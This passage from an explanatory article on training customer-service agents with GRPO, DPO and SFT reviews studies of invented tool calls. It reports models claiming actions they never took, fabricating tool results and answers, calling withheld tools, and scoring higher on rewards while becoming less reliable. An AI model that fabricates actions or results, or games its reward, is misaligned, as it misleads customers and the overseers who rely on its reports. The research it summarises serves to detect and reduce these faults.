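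Their remedy, iterative reward calibration, sets each kind of call's score in proportion to its correlation with success, and to zero if the correlation is negligible. The score for lookups fell from 0.3 to 0, and the score for changes outside the answer key from 0.1 to −0.1. The revised advantage formula discounts later rewards by a tenth per turn and adds only 0.3 of the outcome advantage:

advantage at turn k = normalised(discounted turn scores from k onwards + discounted outcome) + 0.3 × normalised outcome

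After each change they check that the advantages point in the intended direction, and repeat if not. Two or three rounds were enough.

The results give only weak support for the method. Calibration beat the simple outcome reward by 1.5 points, or three of 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. If the outcome is the only reward, the turn-level formula reduces to ordinary GRPO, so the gap between 54% and 68% presumably reflects other settings, such as the number of steps (480 against 60). Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point loss from the first turn scores to a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment), 25% to updates spread over uninformative calls, and only 5% to advantages that pointed the wrong way.

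Calibration also depends on how the shop defines success. If the shop judged success only by the final database state, asking for confirmation before a refund might not correlate with success and so receive no reward. To reward confirmation, the shop would have to count skipping it as a failure before calibrating.

Scoring each call can create a different problem by discouraging later calls. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards that normalises all the step scores in a group together. This pooling penalises later calls in a rollout, which tend to score lower than first calls because they build on earlier mistakes. The agent in Ma and colleagues' simpler method learned to make fewer calls for this reason.

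Suppose each of the shop's eight rollouts makes two calls, which score 0.9 and 0.7, and four of the rollouts make a third, which scores 0.5. The 20 scores average 0.74. The third call gets a normalised score of −1.6, even though 0.5 is typical for a third call. If that call is `read_policy`, training teaches the agent to skip it.

Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first calls with first calls, second with second, and so on. The agent averaged 2.72 calls per question, compared with 2.36 using pooled scores, and its accuracy was 42.47%, compared with 41.18%. The accuracy gain is small, but the change in behaviour appeared on all seven sets of questions. The method still assumes that calls in the same position do similar work. If one rollout's second call reads the policy and another's pays the refund, comparing their scores makes little sense.

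### Imitation, pairs and fresh attempts

SFT doesn't weight its example conversations by advantage. It treats them all as equally good and raises the probability of every token in them by minimising −ln P(example). The shop can use SFT to teach a procedure that the agent has never tried, such as asking for a missing order number. But SFT can't learn what to avoid from a conversation that shows a breach, so the shop has to leave that conversation out.

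DPO can use the breach, if someone pairs it with a better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the goal of earning a high reward without drifting far from a reference model. The ideal model for this goal gives an answer y the probability

P(y) = P_ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward implied by any model:

r(y) = β × ln(P(y) ÷ P_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

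Z is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is therefore

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(w) ÷ P_ref(w)) − ln(P(l) ÷ P_ref(l))])

with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The agent's own probabilities take the place of a reward model.

In the pair for day 41, w declines the refund and l pays it. Before training, the agent and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of declining and halves the probability of paying, the bracket is ln 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the probability of declining halved and the probability of paying fell to an eighth of its starting value. The agent would then be less likely to give either answer, and the lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody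 labelled. The shop therefore can't judge DPO by its loss and has to count failures in new conversations.

| Method | What it can learn from | What it can't learn from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Good conversations, including ones the agent would never have produced | Conversations that show what to avoid |
| DPO | Labelled contrasts, including breaches too rare to sample | Mistakes that no pair contains, such as new ones that arise during training |
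| GRPO | The current agent's own successes and failures, with real tool results | Behaviour that never occurs in its attempts, or that the scorer can't detect |

*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that fresh attempts help. It compared two ways of training a model to imitate correct solutions to mathematics problems. One used solutions the model had generated before this training, and the other used solutions it generated as it changed during training. The results were similar at first, but fresh solutions had a clear advantage later, when the model differed more from its starting version. Neither method used GRPO's advantage formula, so the result isn't evidence for that formula.

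The methods can also be used in sequence. GRPO needs some good attempts to reinforce, so Liu began with SFT, after which 45% of rollouts earned some credit for correct tool calls. GRPO raised this to 78%. Liu then used DPO to target the improper remarks that the automated compliance check missed. The reference model for DPO was the agent after GRPO training, so the penalty for drifting from it helped preserve what the agent had learned about using tools.

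## Experiments in which training raised or lowered invented tool calls

GRPO raised the rate of invented tool calls in one controlled experiment and lowered it in another. The most obvious difference is that the model in the experiment where the rate fell also trained on requests that no tool could meet, while in the other experiment a supplied tool could always do the job.

### A training run that made invention worse

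Concern about this problem grew with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. Transluce, a research organisation, reported in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Prerelease o3 Model* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. Transluce couldn't tell whether training had caused this, because outsiders had no copy of the model from before the training. Yin and colleagues therefore trained a model themselves and tested it during training.

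Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of synthetic tasks, SynTool. Each task supplies tools, a question that requires combining them, and software that runs the calls. The reward depended only on the outcome, and the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and tested each copy on SimpleToolHalluBench, which withholds the tool that each query needs.

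The table shows the results, along with a run that left out the reasoning step and two attempts to repair the trained model.

| Version of the model | Invents when no tool is offered | Invents when an irrelevant tool is offered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then a prompt instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
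| GRPO with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

GRPO with reasoning doubled the task reward and raised the model's multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard by about ten points. A team that watched only those numbers would have called the run a success. The model's scores on two tests of instruction following fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, so it had not simply become worse at following instructions.

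Yin and colleagues also used GRPO to train the same model on school mathematics problems, without any tools. Both invention rates again rose as training went on, so the effect didn't require training on tool tasks. They show the rise in a chart but give no figures.

### How much of the rise comes from reasoning

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase. Their best evidence is the training run without reasoning, which used the same data, reward and settings. In that run, the rate of invented tool calls when no tool was available rose by less than seven percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 296 queries.

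However, the model also learned much less in the run without reasoning, where its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 in the run with reasoning. If the rate of invented tool calls rose in proportion to reward, a model that reached a reward of 0.28 would invent them in about 49% of cases. The smaller gain in reward would then account for about 41 of the 49 points between the two runs, and reasoning for only the remaining eight. A fairer test would compare the run without reasoning with a copy of the model saved early in the run with reasoning, when its reward was also 0.28.

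Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which provides another test that requires no training. When an irrelevant tool was available, turning reasoning on raised the rate of invented tool calls from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% for the larger Qwen3-32B. The prompt may have contributed, because in this test Yin and colleagues gave reasoning models a different prompt, with an instruction to think first and then call functions. Neither prompt mentioned that the model could say no tool fits.

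The controlled training run used a small model, but the pattern also appears in much larger ones. Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models or settings. In every pair, the reasoning version invented tool calls more often in both tests. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Model | No tool: ordinary version | No tool: reasoning version | Irrelevant tool: ordinary version | Irrelevant tool: reasoning version |
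|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The consistency is impressive, but most of these differences are far smaller than the jump to 90.2%. The comparisons are also less controlled than a training experiment, because the developers may have changed much besides reasoning between versions.

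*HalluWorld* (2026) varied how much two more recent models reasoned in a grid world, a simple simulated environment where the correct answers are known. GPT-5.5 made false statements 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. The test doesn't involve missing tools, so it can't rule out the effect that Yin and colleagues found, but more reasoning evidently doesn't make every model invent much more.

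How much reasoning a model wastes may matter more than whether it reasons at all. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward that discourages redundant thinking improved abstention on questions that lack necessary information. Those questions don't involve tools.

To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues also measured how similar the model's internal activity was before and after GRPO, on a scale where 1 means identical. After training on mathematics, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool queries, which they interpret as damage to the model's handling of tools. A result in their appendix complicates this interpretation. After training on tool tasks, activity changed by about the same amount for tool tasks and mathematics, with similarity falling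 to about 0.87 in the early layers. They say they don't have a full causal explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the training never rewarded abstention. Each SynTool task came with enough tools to solve it, and each mathematics problem had an answer. An attempt that ended with "I can't do this" therefore always scored worse than one that succeeded, and GRPO made such attempts less likely. Reasoning could make the problem worse by giving the model more room to justify answering. Repeating the reasoning run with some unanswerable requests, and rewarding the model for saying it can't answer them, would separate these explanations, but Yin and colleagues did not do this.

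### Repairing the trained model

Once the model had learned to invent tools, instructing it not to use any that the prompt didn't provide hardly helped. When Yin and colleagues added this instruction, the rate at which the model invented tools when none were available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

DPO worked better. It used two kinds of preference pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response said so, and the rejected one contained a made-up tool and output. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it correctly and the rejected one was a refusal. The reward still fell from 0.45 to 0.34, although the second kind of pair should have stopped the model from becoming passive. DPO reversed about 62% of the increase in invention and 48% of the gain in reward.

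The experiment shows that using DPO to reduce this model's invented tool calls also substantially reduced its ability. One DPO run can't establish that every such reduction does, although Yin and colleagues describe the loss as unavoidable and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a commentary on their work, presents it as a trade-off with no known resolution. The repaired model still earned more reward than the original, so a company that started with the original and ended with the repaired model would have gained ability and lost reliability.

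### Teaching a model what else it can do

Xu and colleagues both reduced invented tool calls and improved task success. Their method, Relign, is based on the idea that a model needs something else to do when it has no suitable tool. They took 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use web services, and left 4,000 unchanged. They replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones and removed a necessary detail from the other 3,000. SFT on these examples taught the model to change tools or talk to the user when it couldn't call a tool correctly.

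For the DPO stage, they let the resulting model attempt the tasks, sampled ten responses in each round, and had GPT-4o sort the calls into correct, invented and undecided. This produced 14,000 to 19,000 preference pairs, depending on the model, with correct calls ranked above requests for help and requests for help ranked above invented calls.

The table compares their average rate of hallucinated calls on RelyToolBench with the rates from other kinds of training. ToolLLaMA is an older 7-billion-parameter model built for tool use.

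| Training | ToolLLaMA | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool examples | 56.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward for the whole attempt | 55.8% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards for each step | 56.2% | 52.9% | 46.5% |
| DPO alone | 41.1% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| SFT alone | 29.0% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Relign (SFT, then DPO) | 18.3% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

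Neither kind of reinforcement learning changed the rates by more than three points. So training for task success doesn't always increase invention, but it doesn't reduce it either. Most of the reduction came from SFT on altered tasks. DPO alone reduced invention only slightly in Llama and Qwen, perhaps because models that rarely ask for help produce few examples of asking to reinforce.

The share of tasks completed without relying on a hallucinated call also rose, from 62.5% to 69.1% for ToolLLaMA, 65.3% to 77.2% for Llama and 65.1% to 73.0% for Qwen. Relign made the models more cautious about calling tools, too. ToolLLaMA's average number of calls per task fell from 3.7 to 0.9, which by itself would lower its hallucination rate. But it also completed more tasks without relying on a hallucinated call, so making fewer calls can't be the whole explanation.

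When Xu and colleagues instead increased Llama's ordinary training data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the model completed more tasks, but its hallucination rate stayed the same or rose slightly. They suggest that ToolBench contains too few cases where the right response is to give up or ask. A shop that trains an agent on thousands of successful refunds could have the same problem if none of the examples shows an agent saying it can't track a parcel.

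The experiment's main weakness is that its training and test are so alike. Xu and colleagues altered the test tasks in the same ways as the training tasks, and GPT-4o both labelled the training calls and judged the final ones. The reductions were smaller but consistent on APIBench, a separate test of calls to machine-learning software. The rate fell from 9.7% to 6.4% in one setting and from 7.8% to 3.2% in another, while accuracy rose slightly.

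### GRPO with requests that no tool can meet

Including impossible requests in training isn't enough if agents earn no reward for declining them. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures, and some of its training tasks are impossible. An agent that correctly gives up on one of these earns nothing, but one that keeps trying can earn up to 0.3 if some of its calls match the expected ones. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the reward taught its agents to abstain.

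Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, did reward abstention. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, and rewarded it for choosing correctly at each decision between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for information and saying that it was unable to help. The training requests came from *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when to use tools, which also measures how often a model calls a tool when it has no tools.

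The table includes both TRUST, which is Zhou and colleagues' own variant, and SAGE, an earlier method that guides the model's decisions without training it. A false direct answer is one the model makes up instead of calling the tool it needed.

| Version of the model | Calls a tool when none is offered | False direct answers | Accuracy on When2Call | Berkeley multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
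| Original | 41.5% | 17.1% | 69.4% | 52.0 |
| GRPO | 5.7% | 24.8% | 72.5% | 22.8 |
| GRPO with TRUST | 17.8% | 5.1% | 80.8% | 49.6 |
| SAGE, no training | 0.0% | 8.9% | 73.4% | 41.5 |

Ordinary GRPO cut invented calls by 36 percentage points, even though the model reasons before it acts. This is the best direct evidence that GRPO and reasoning do not inevitably produce the result Yin and colleagues found. But the model then made up answers more often, so invented answers may have replaced some of the invented calls. At the shop, that could make things worse, with fewer calls to `track_parcel` but more customers given a made-up location for their parcel.

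The multi-turn score also fell by more than half. The model had been trained on single decisions, while longer conversations require many in sequence. Plain GRPO scores better than TRUST on invented calls but worse in the other three columns.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence for the weaknesses of ordinary GRPO. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own response. Among wrong decisions, the share made with high confidence rose from 34.5% to 70.2% after training. TRUST tries to prevent this by increasing the reward for a right decision when the model assigns it a much higher probability than a wrong one.

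TRUST worked better overall, but it's not clear that this mechanism is the reason. The printed formula gives every attempt in a group the same confidence factor. GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation, which would largely cancel this shared factor. The factor would still change how much the choice of action counts relative to the wording and format of the response. Repeating the experiment with several training runs would help show whether the gain is reliable.

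In another comparison in the same paper, on longer conversations, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters using GRPO and a checklist of what the agent should accomplish. The trained model called a tool in 75.4% of the cases where none was available. They then repeated the training after labelling the right action at up to two important moments in each conversation, including moments when the agent should ask or decline. The rate fell to 49.9%, false direct answers fell from 9.3% to 8.4%, and the multi-turn score rose from 22.5 to 29.9. Rewarding individual decisions therefore removed many of the invented calls that remained with the checklist reward, although a model that invents a call in half of such cases is still unfit for customers.

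### Training gains that don't count inventions

Many recent GRPO experiments improve tool use without measuring whether the agent invents anything. For example, in Scale's April 2026 experiment, Dumitru and colleagues measured coverage (the share of required steps the agent completed) and the share of tasks that reached a pass mark. Coverage rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, and the share of tasks in which the agent completed at least half of the required steps rose from 15.8% to 31.9%.

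They also report that the trained agent had a lower ratio of failed to successful calls, repeated itself less, and usually finished properly instead of reaching the step limit. A lower share of failed calls might mean fewer invented arguments, but calls also fail for other reasons, and a call with a made-up order number can succeed. Yin and colleagues' model also improved on its tasks while inventing far more, so Scale's results provide no evidence either way about invention.

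*ASTRA* (2026) mixed irrelevant tools into the list during reinforcement learning. Agents trained without them performed worst, and those trained with five to nine random extras did better. Agents did best when some extras were very similar to the right tool, some were very different, and some were in between. This suggests that the shop should include some wrong tools that resemble the right one in its training requests. However, *ASTRA* measured performance rather than invented tool calls, and the right tool was always on the list.

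Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, added attempts without tools to each GRPO group so that the model could learn when it didn't need a tool. Their agents made 18% to 25% fewer calls than agents trained with ordinary GRPO and performed 7% to 10% better. Cutting needless calls to real tools saves money and time. But a model that has learned to answer without tools could become more likely to guess an order's status, so the shop would need to test for that separately.

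### What the harness can prevent

A deployer can stop calls to unknown tools without training. In constrained decoding, the software blocks any text that couldn't continue a valid call at each step as the model writes. Once the shop's model begins a tool name, it can produce only `find_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` or `hand_over`. A name check is simpler and runs on the finished call.

Constrained decoding can replace an invented tool call with a valid but useless one. If the software blocks the model from writing `track_parcel`, the model may choose `find_order` instead, even though it doesn't help with the request. The shop should make sure the model can always stop and write to the customer. A name check has the advantage of returning an error that explains what went wrong, so the model can reconsider.

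*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested how the interface affects invented tool calls. Ten models each received 60 prompts designed to provoke bad calls, once through an interface meant to enforce the tool list and once through one that only described the tools in the prompt. The models invented 3 tool names through the first interface and 34 through the second. All 3 came from the weakest small models, which suggests that the interface did not fully constrain their output. Without enforcement, larger models did not reliably make fewer errors. One with 675 billion parameters had the same overall error rate as one with 8 billion.

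The enforced interface also made several models stop acting. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.8 made an invalid call on 13% of the prompts, always by using the wrong type of value rather than inventing a tool. With enforcement, it made no invalid calls, but it made no call on 70% of the prompts. Declining may have been right for many of these, since Iyer wrote the prompts to provoke errors.

Extending the check to arguments stops more faulty calls, but not those with a wrong value of the right type. Iyer wrote 400 calls that used one tool's name with arguments meant for another, and 61 of them (15%) passed because the two tools accepted the same kind of input. In a catalogue of tools modelled on real ones, where fewer tools shared argument names, 1.5% passed. Several of the shop's tools take an order number, so the check would pass a well-formed request to refund an order that the customer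 only wanted to look up.

A name check is also insufficient when an agent uses tools from several suppliers, because two suppliers may offer tools with the same name. The check will then accept a call that doesn't identify which tool the model meant. When Iyer tested the ten models in such a setting, 114 of their 154 faulty calls used a name that more than one supplier offered. For these agents, the harness should also require the supplier's name.

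Simple checks still prevent real damage, as a case in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) shows. In a simulated trading task, the test removed `place_order` from the list of available tools, and a user asked to buy shares. The model, xLAM-2-8b, called the missing tool anyway, with correct arguments. When the test restored the tool at the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order, which implies that the simulator had carried out the first call. Checking the tool's name against the list would have stopped that first call. People reviewed 78 such failures by this model, and 92.3% involved a call to the missing tool.

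Another model in that paper, Qwen3-8B, failed in a way that no check on calls would catch. A user asked it to fill a car's tank and start the engine, but the test withheld the tool for filling the tank. The model started the engine without mentioning the fuel. When the tool was available but the user hadn't said how much fuel to add, the model correctly asked. A model that has learned to ask about missing details may therefore still fail to report a missing tool, so the shop's training set needs examples of both.

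The harness also misses false reports. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the untrained Qwen2.5 wrote that it had used a restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". It had no tools and sent no call, so the harness had nothing to check. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which agents make a valid call, get nothing usable back, and report a value anyway.

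A harness can remove invented tool names without any training, so experiments that change both the harness and the training are weak evidence about the effect of training. For example, Liu reports a large fall in invented tool names, but the system also listed the valid tools at every step and rejected unknown ones. Zhou and colleagues tested two methods that involve no training. SAGE did better than ordinary GRPO in all four columns of their results, but AUQ slightly increased both invented calls and false direct answers.

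### Guiding the agent through the policy

Some methods without training guide the whole conversation rather than single calls. In PolicyGuide, published in August 2026, Kang and colleagues use a language model to turn the company's policy into a flowchart once, in advance. Before each reply to the customer, a separate checker model identifies which step the agent has reached and gives it the policy's next requirement. The checker accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer can't get a refund just by claiming that her kettle arrived last week.

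If the agent tries to change the database too early, the software removes the call and returns the missing step. To avoid getting stuck, it does this only once per customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the forbidden call will succeed. The shop would want a stricter block for payments.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the checker, on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench.

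| Domain | Success on one attempt: alone | Success on one attempt: guided | Success on all four attempts: alone | Success on all four attempts: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 77.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 80.9% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 86.6% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The guidance made a large difference in telecom, where the policy has long sequences of checks and repairs. In retail, the domain most like the kitchenware shop, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. A company whose policy consists mainly of separate rules probably needs good checks on dates and amounts more than a flowchart.

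Putting the flowchart in the agent's prompt without the separate checker worked much less well than the full system. On 40 telecom tasks, success on all four attempts rose from 25.0% to 32.5% with the flowchart alone, and to 67.5% with the checker added. On 40 retail tasks, the flowchart alone reduced success from 57.5% to 35.0%.

PolicyGuide also helped the agent resist customers who lied about being eligible. In 20 airline tasks with such customers, the agent made a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts without PolicyGuide and 8.7% with it. The tests did not measure invented tool calls, and all the customers were simulated.

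PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, or around $4,000 a month for a shop with 10,000 monthly conversations. A trained agent could be cheaper over time if it worked as well with only simple checks on its calls, but Kang and colleagues did not test one. They note that companies often can't train the large commercial models their agents use, which leaves only guidance and checks.

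## Testing whether a gain holds outside the evaluation set

Training can lower an agent's failure rate on a test without making it more reliable for customers. The agent may have adapted to the test's tools, wording or judge, or the team may have picked the version that happened to score best. Yin and colleagues found that scores can improve even as invented tool calls increase.

### The luckiest of ten checkpoints

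During training, a team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and usually keeps the one that scores best on a test. Suppose the kitchenware shop saves ten checkpoints that are equally good, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and scores each on 450 answers. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 450) = 1.41 percentage points

The lowest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. The lowest-scoring checkpoint therefore has a measured failure rate of 7.8%, about 2.2 points below its true rate, even though it is no better than the other nine. This error grows as the shop compares more checkpoints.

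| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average apparent advantage of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points |

These figures apply when each checkpoint answers different requests. Teams normally give all checkpoints the same requests, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. If r is the correlation between two checkpoints' scores, the advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the 2.2 points become about 1.5. But if the shared requests are easy, all ten checkpoints will look better than they are.

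Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still makes sense when the checkpoints really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of s and each measured rate has a standard error of e, then on average s² ÷ (s² + e²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. When s equals e, that share is half. To find out how good the winner is, the shop has to test it on requests that weren't used to choose it.

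Stoianov and colleagues shortlisted checkpoints for their bank agent on an original set of 500 conversations, then tested the final SFT and GRPO agents on another 500 from two weeks later. The second set excluded any customer who appeared in the training data or the first set.

| | SFT, original set | GRPO, original set | SFT, later set | GRPO, later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers flagged | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.2% | 7.1% |
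| Conversations with a text answer | 60.2% | 88.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% |
| Customer's need addressed | 80.4% | 71.5% | 77.2% | 69.3% |

The gap in flagged answers was 4.1 points on the later set, compared with 5.0 on the original, so GRPO kept 82% of its advantage. Both agents did better on the later conversations, and GRPO's rate was 37% below SFT's on both sets, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that luck helped GRPO the first time. GRPO's weaknesses also persisted. It addressed the customer's need less often than SFT, and both agents gave a flagged answer in about 6% of all conversations.

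The later set is too small to show how much of the gain survived. If the answers are independent samples from a single run, the 4.1-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. Both sets also came from requests that an older bot had passed to staff, and the same judge scored them. The check therefore addresses lucky selection and two weeks of change in what customers ask, but not other ways the gain could depend on the test, such as the source of the requests or the choice of judge.

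Selection is a greater risk in the experiments by Modecrua and colleagues, who compared eight versions of their training on the same 50 airline tasks they used for their final results. For one version of their 4-billion-parameter agent, they list success rates from 59.1% to 66.7%. They reported the highest as their main result, 2.9 points above the untrained model. With 200 independent results per checkpoint, the best of three equally good checkpoints would, on average, appear 2.9 points better than it is by luck. The 11.5-point gain of their larger agent is harder to explain this way.

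### When training and testing use the same judge

Testing on new conversations doesn't help if the judge misses the same kinds of faults in them. Suppose the shop's agent fails in 12% of conversations, and the judge detects only half of these failures. Training against that judge might reduce the detectable failures from 6% to 1% of conversations and leave the others at 6%. By the judge's measure, failures would fall by five-sixths, but the true rate would fall only from 12% to 7%.

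This problem, known as reward over-optimisation, is older than today's agents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a "true" score to compare with the reward, and asking people throughout training would have cost too much, so a large reward model took the place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score highly with the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true score:

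improvement in true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, which measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times that distance. Penalising drift from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training sooner. The experiment used text answers, so its constants don't transfer to agents with tools, but it shows why a rising reward is not enough evidence to keep training.

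Modecrua and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their 4-billion-parameter agent. When they rewarded only the correct outcome, its test score improved slightly in the first 60 steps and declined significantly after step 70. Their reward was based on a database check, however, so the decline may have come from overfitting to the training tasks or unstable training rather than a faulty scorer.

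Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech used GPT-5.5 to write and filter the example conversations for SFT, score the GRPO attempts and judge the final test. To check whether the result depended on this one model, they gave the same answers and judging instructions to three other models.

| Judge | SFT answers flagged | GRPO answers flagged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% | 37% |
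| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% | 67% |

All four judges ranked GRPO ahead of SFT, and the difference was statistically significant with each. The relative reduction was larger with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which come from other developers, than with GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply favouring answers trained to suit it. But GRPO's absolute error rate ranged from 1.5% to 9.5% across the judges, so the shop would need to calibrate a judge against human ratings before treating its figure as the agent's true error rate. The judges also shared the same instructions, so a rule missing from those instructions would be missing for all four.

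### A better score for the wrong thing

Stoianov and colleagues trained an agent to imitate operators' style. It did well on new conversations, as scored by a judge that agreed fairly well with people, but it did worse when deployed. The researchers had sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and written an answer template for each, with placeholders for amounts and dates. During training, one judge scored how closely an answer followed the template's steps, detail and tone. Another score, for whether the answer met the customer's need, came from the same judge that measured this on the test. The reward combined the two scores.

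GPT-5.5 then chose between answers from the style-trained agent and the final GRPO agent on conversations outside both the training data and the 500-conversation test, with each pair shown in both orders. The style-trained agent won 74.2% of the 415 votes that weren't ties. On 1,500 other pairs, GPT-5.5's choices had agreed reasonably well with the majority of three people (kappa 0.63). The style-trained agent also scored slightly higher on meeting the customer's need in the offline test, 72.4% to 71.5%.

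In a trial with about 3,800 customers per agent, the style-trained agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent, so resembling an operator evidently didn't make an agent better at closing conversations without one. The share of text answers the judge had flagged offline did rank the two agents correctly, at 23.5% for the style-trained agent and 8.6% for the final one. The shop should therefore be suspicious when an agent improves on what its reward mainly measures but gets worse on something the reward gives less weight.

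### Shared prompts, templates and recycled failures

Stoianov and colleagues trained and tested their agents with the same harness, including the prompts, tools and checks on calls. This is sensible if the deployed agent will use the same harness, but the result may not hold after a change. The final agent's flag rate was 8.6% when it could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 12.7% with a limit of 1,000, and 15.3% with reasoning off. A company that turned off reasoning to save money would lose much of the reliability it had measured.

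On 207 conversations that required the knowledge base, replacing the agent's keyword search results with exactly the right passages barely changed the flag rate, which went from 8.3% to 8.2%. The agent therefore needed its reasoning to do well, but not perfect search results.

Test requests can also be too similar to training requests even when none are exact copies. Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks of τ²-bench by combining small problems, such as a phone in airplane mode, from 15 groups. They selected 114 of the resulting 2,285 tasks for the benchmark. An agent trained on the other 2,171 would not have seen any of the test tasks, but it could have practised nearly every problem in them. The same would happen if the shop generated 1,000 refund requests from one template and split them at random into training and test sets. It should instead keep all requests from some templates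 out of training, such as all the requests about gifts.

Liu's system collected failures from live service every week. These are useful for training but make a misleading test, even if the shop keeps them out of the training data. Suppose the untrained agent fails at random on 10% of attempts at every request. The shop collects 100 failed conversations, trains the agent on other data, and tries the 100 requests again. The trained agent fails ten times, a 90% drop, but the untrained agent would also have failed only about ten times on a second attempt. To measure the effect of training, the shop has to rerun both agents on the same requests.

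Returning customers can also create overlap between the training and test sets. If a customer complains about the same kettle on Monday and Thursday, one conversation could end up in training and the other in the test. The shop should assign each customer to one set before anyone reads the conversations. It can use the held-out failures to check whether old faults have returned, but it still needs a random sample of traffic to estimate how often the agent fails.

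### Customers played by a language model

Most tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer, and some teams now train with one too. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, uses one during reinforcement learning. The simulator controls when the customer reveals information and how the customer reacts to mistakes, so the choice of simulator can affect the result, as *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out. An agent trained with customers who always give their order number at once gets little practice asking for it, and may invent one when a real customer doesn't provide it.

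*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic these simulated customers are. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and success was judged the same way, by the final database. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

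The table compares people with customers played by GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
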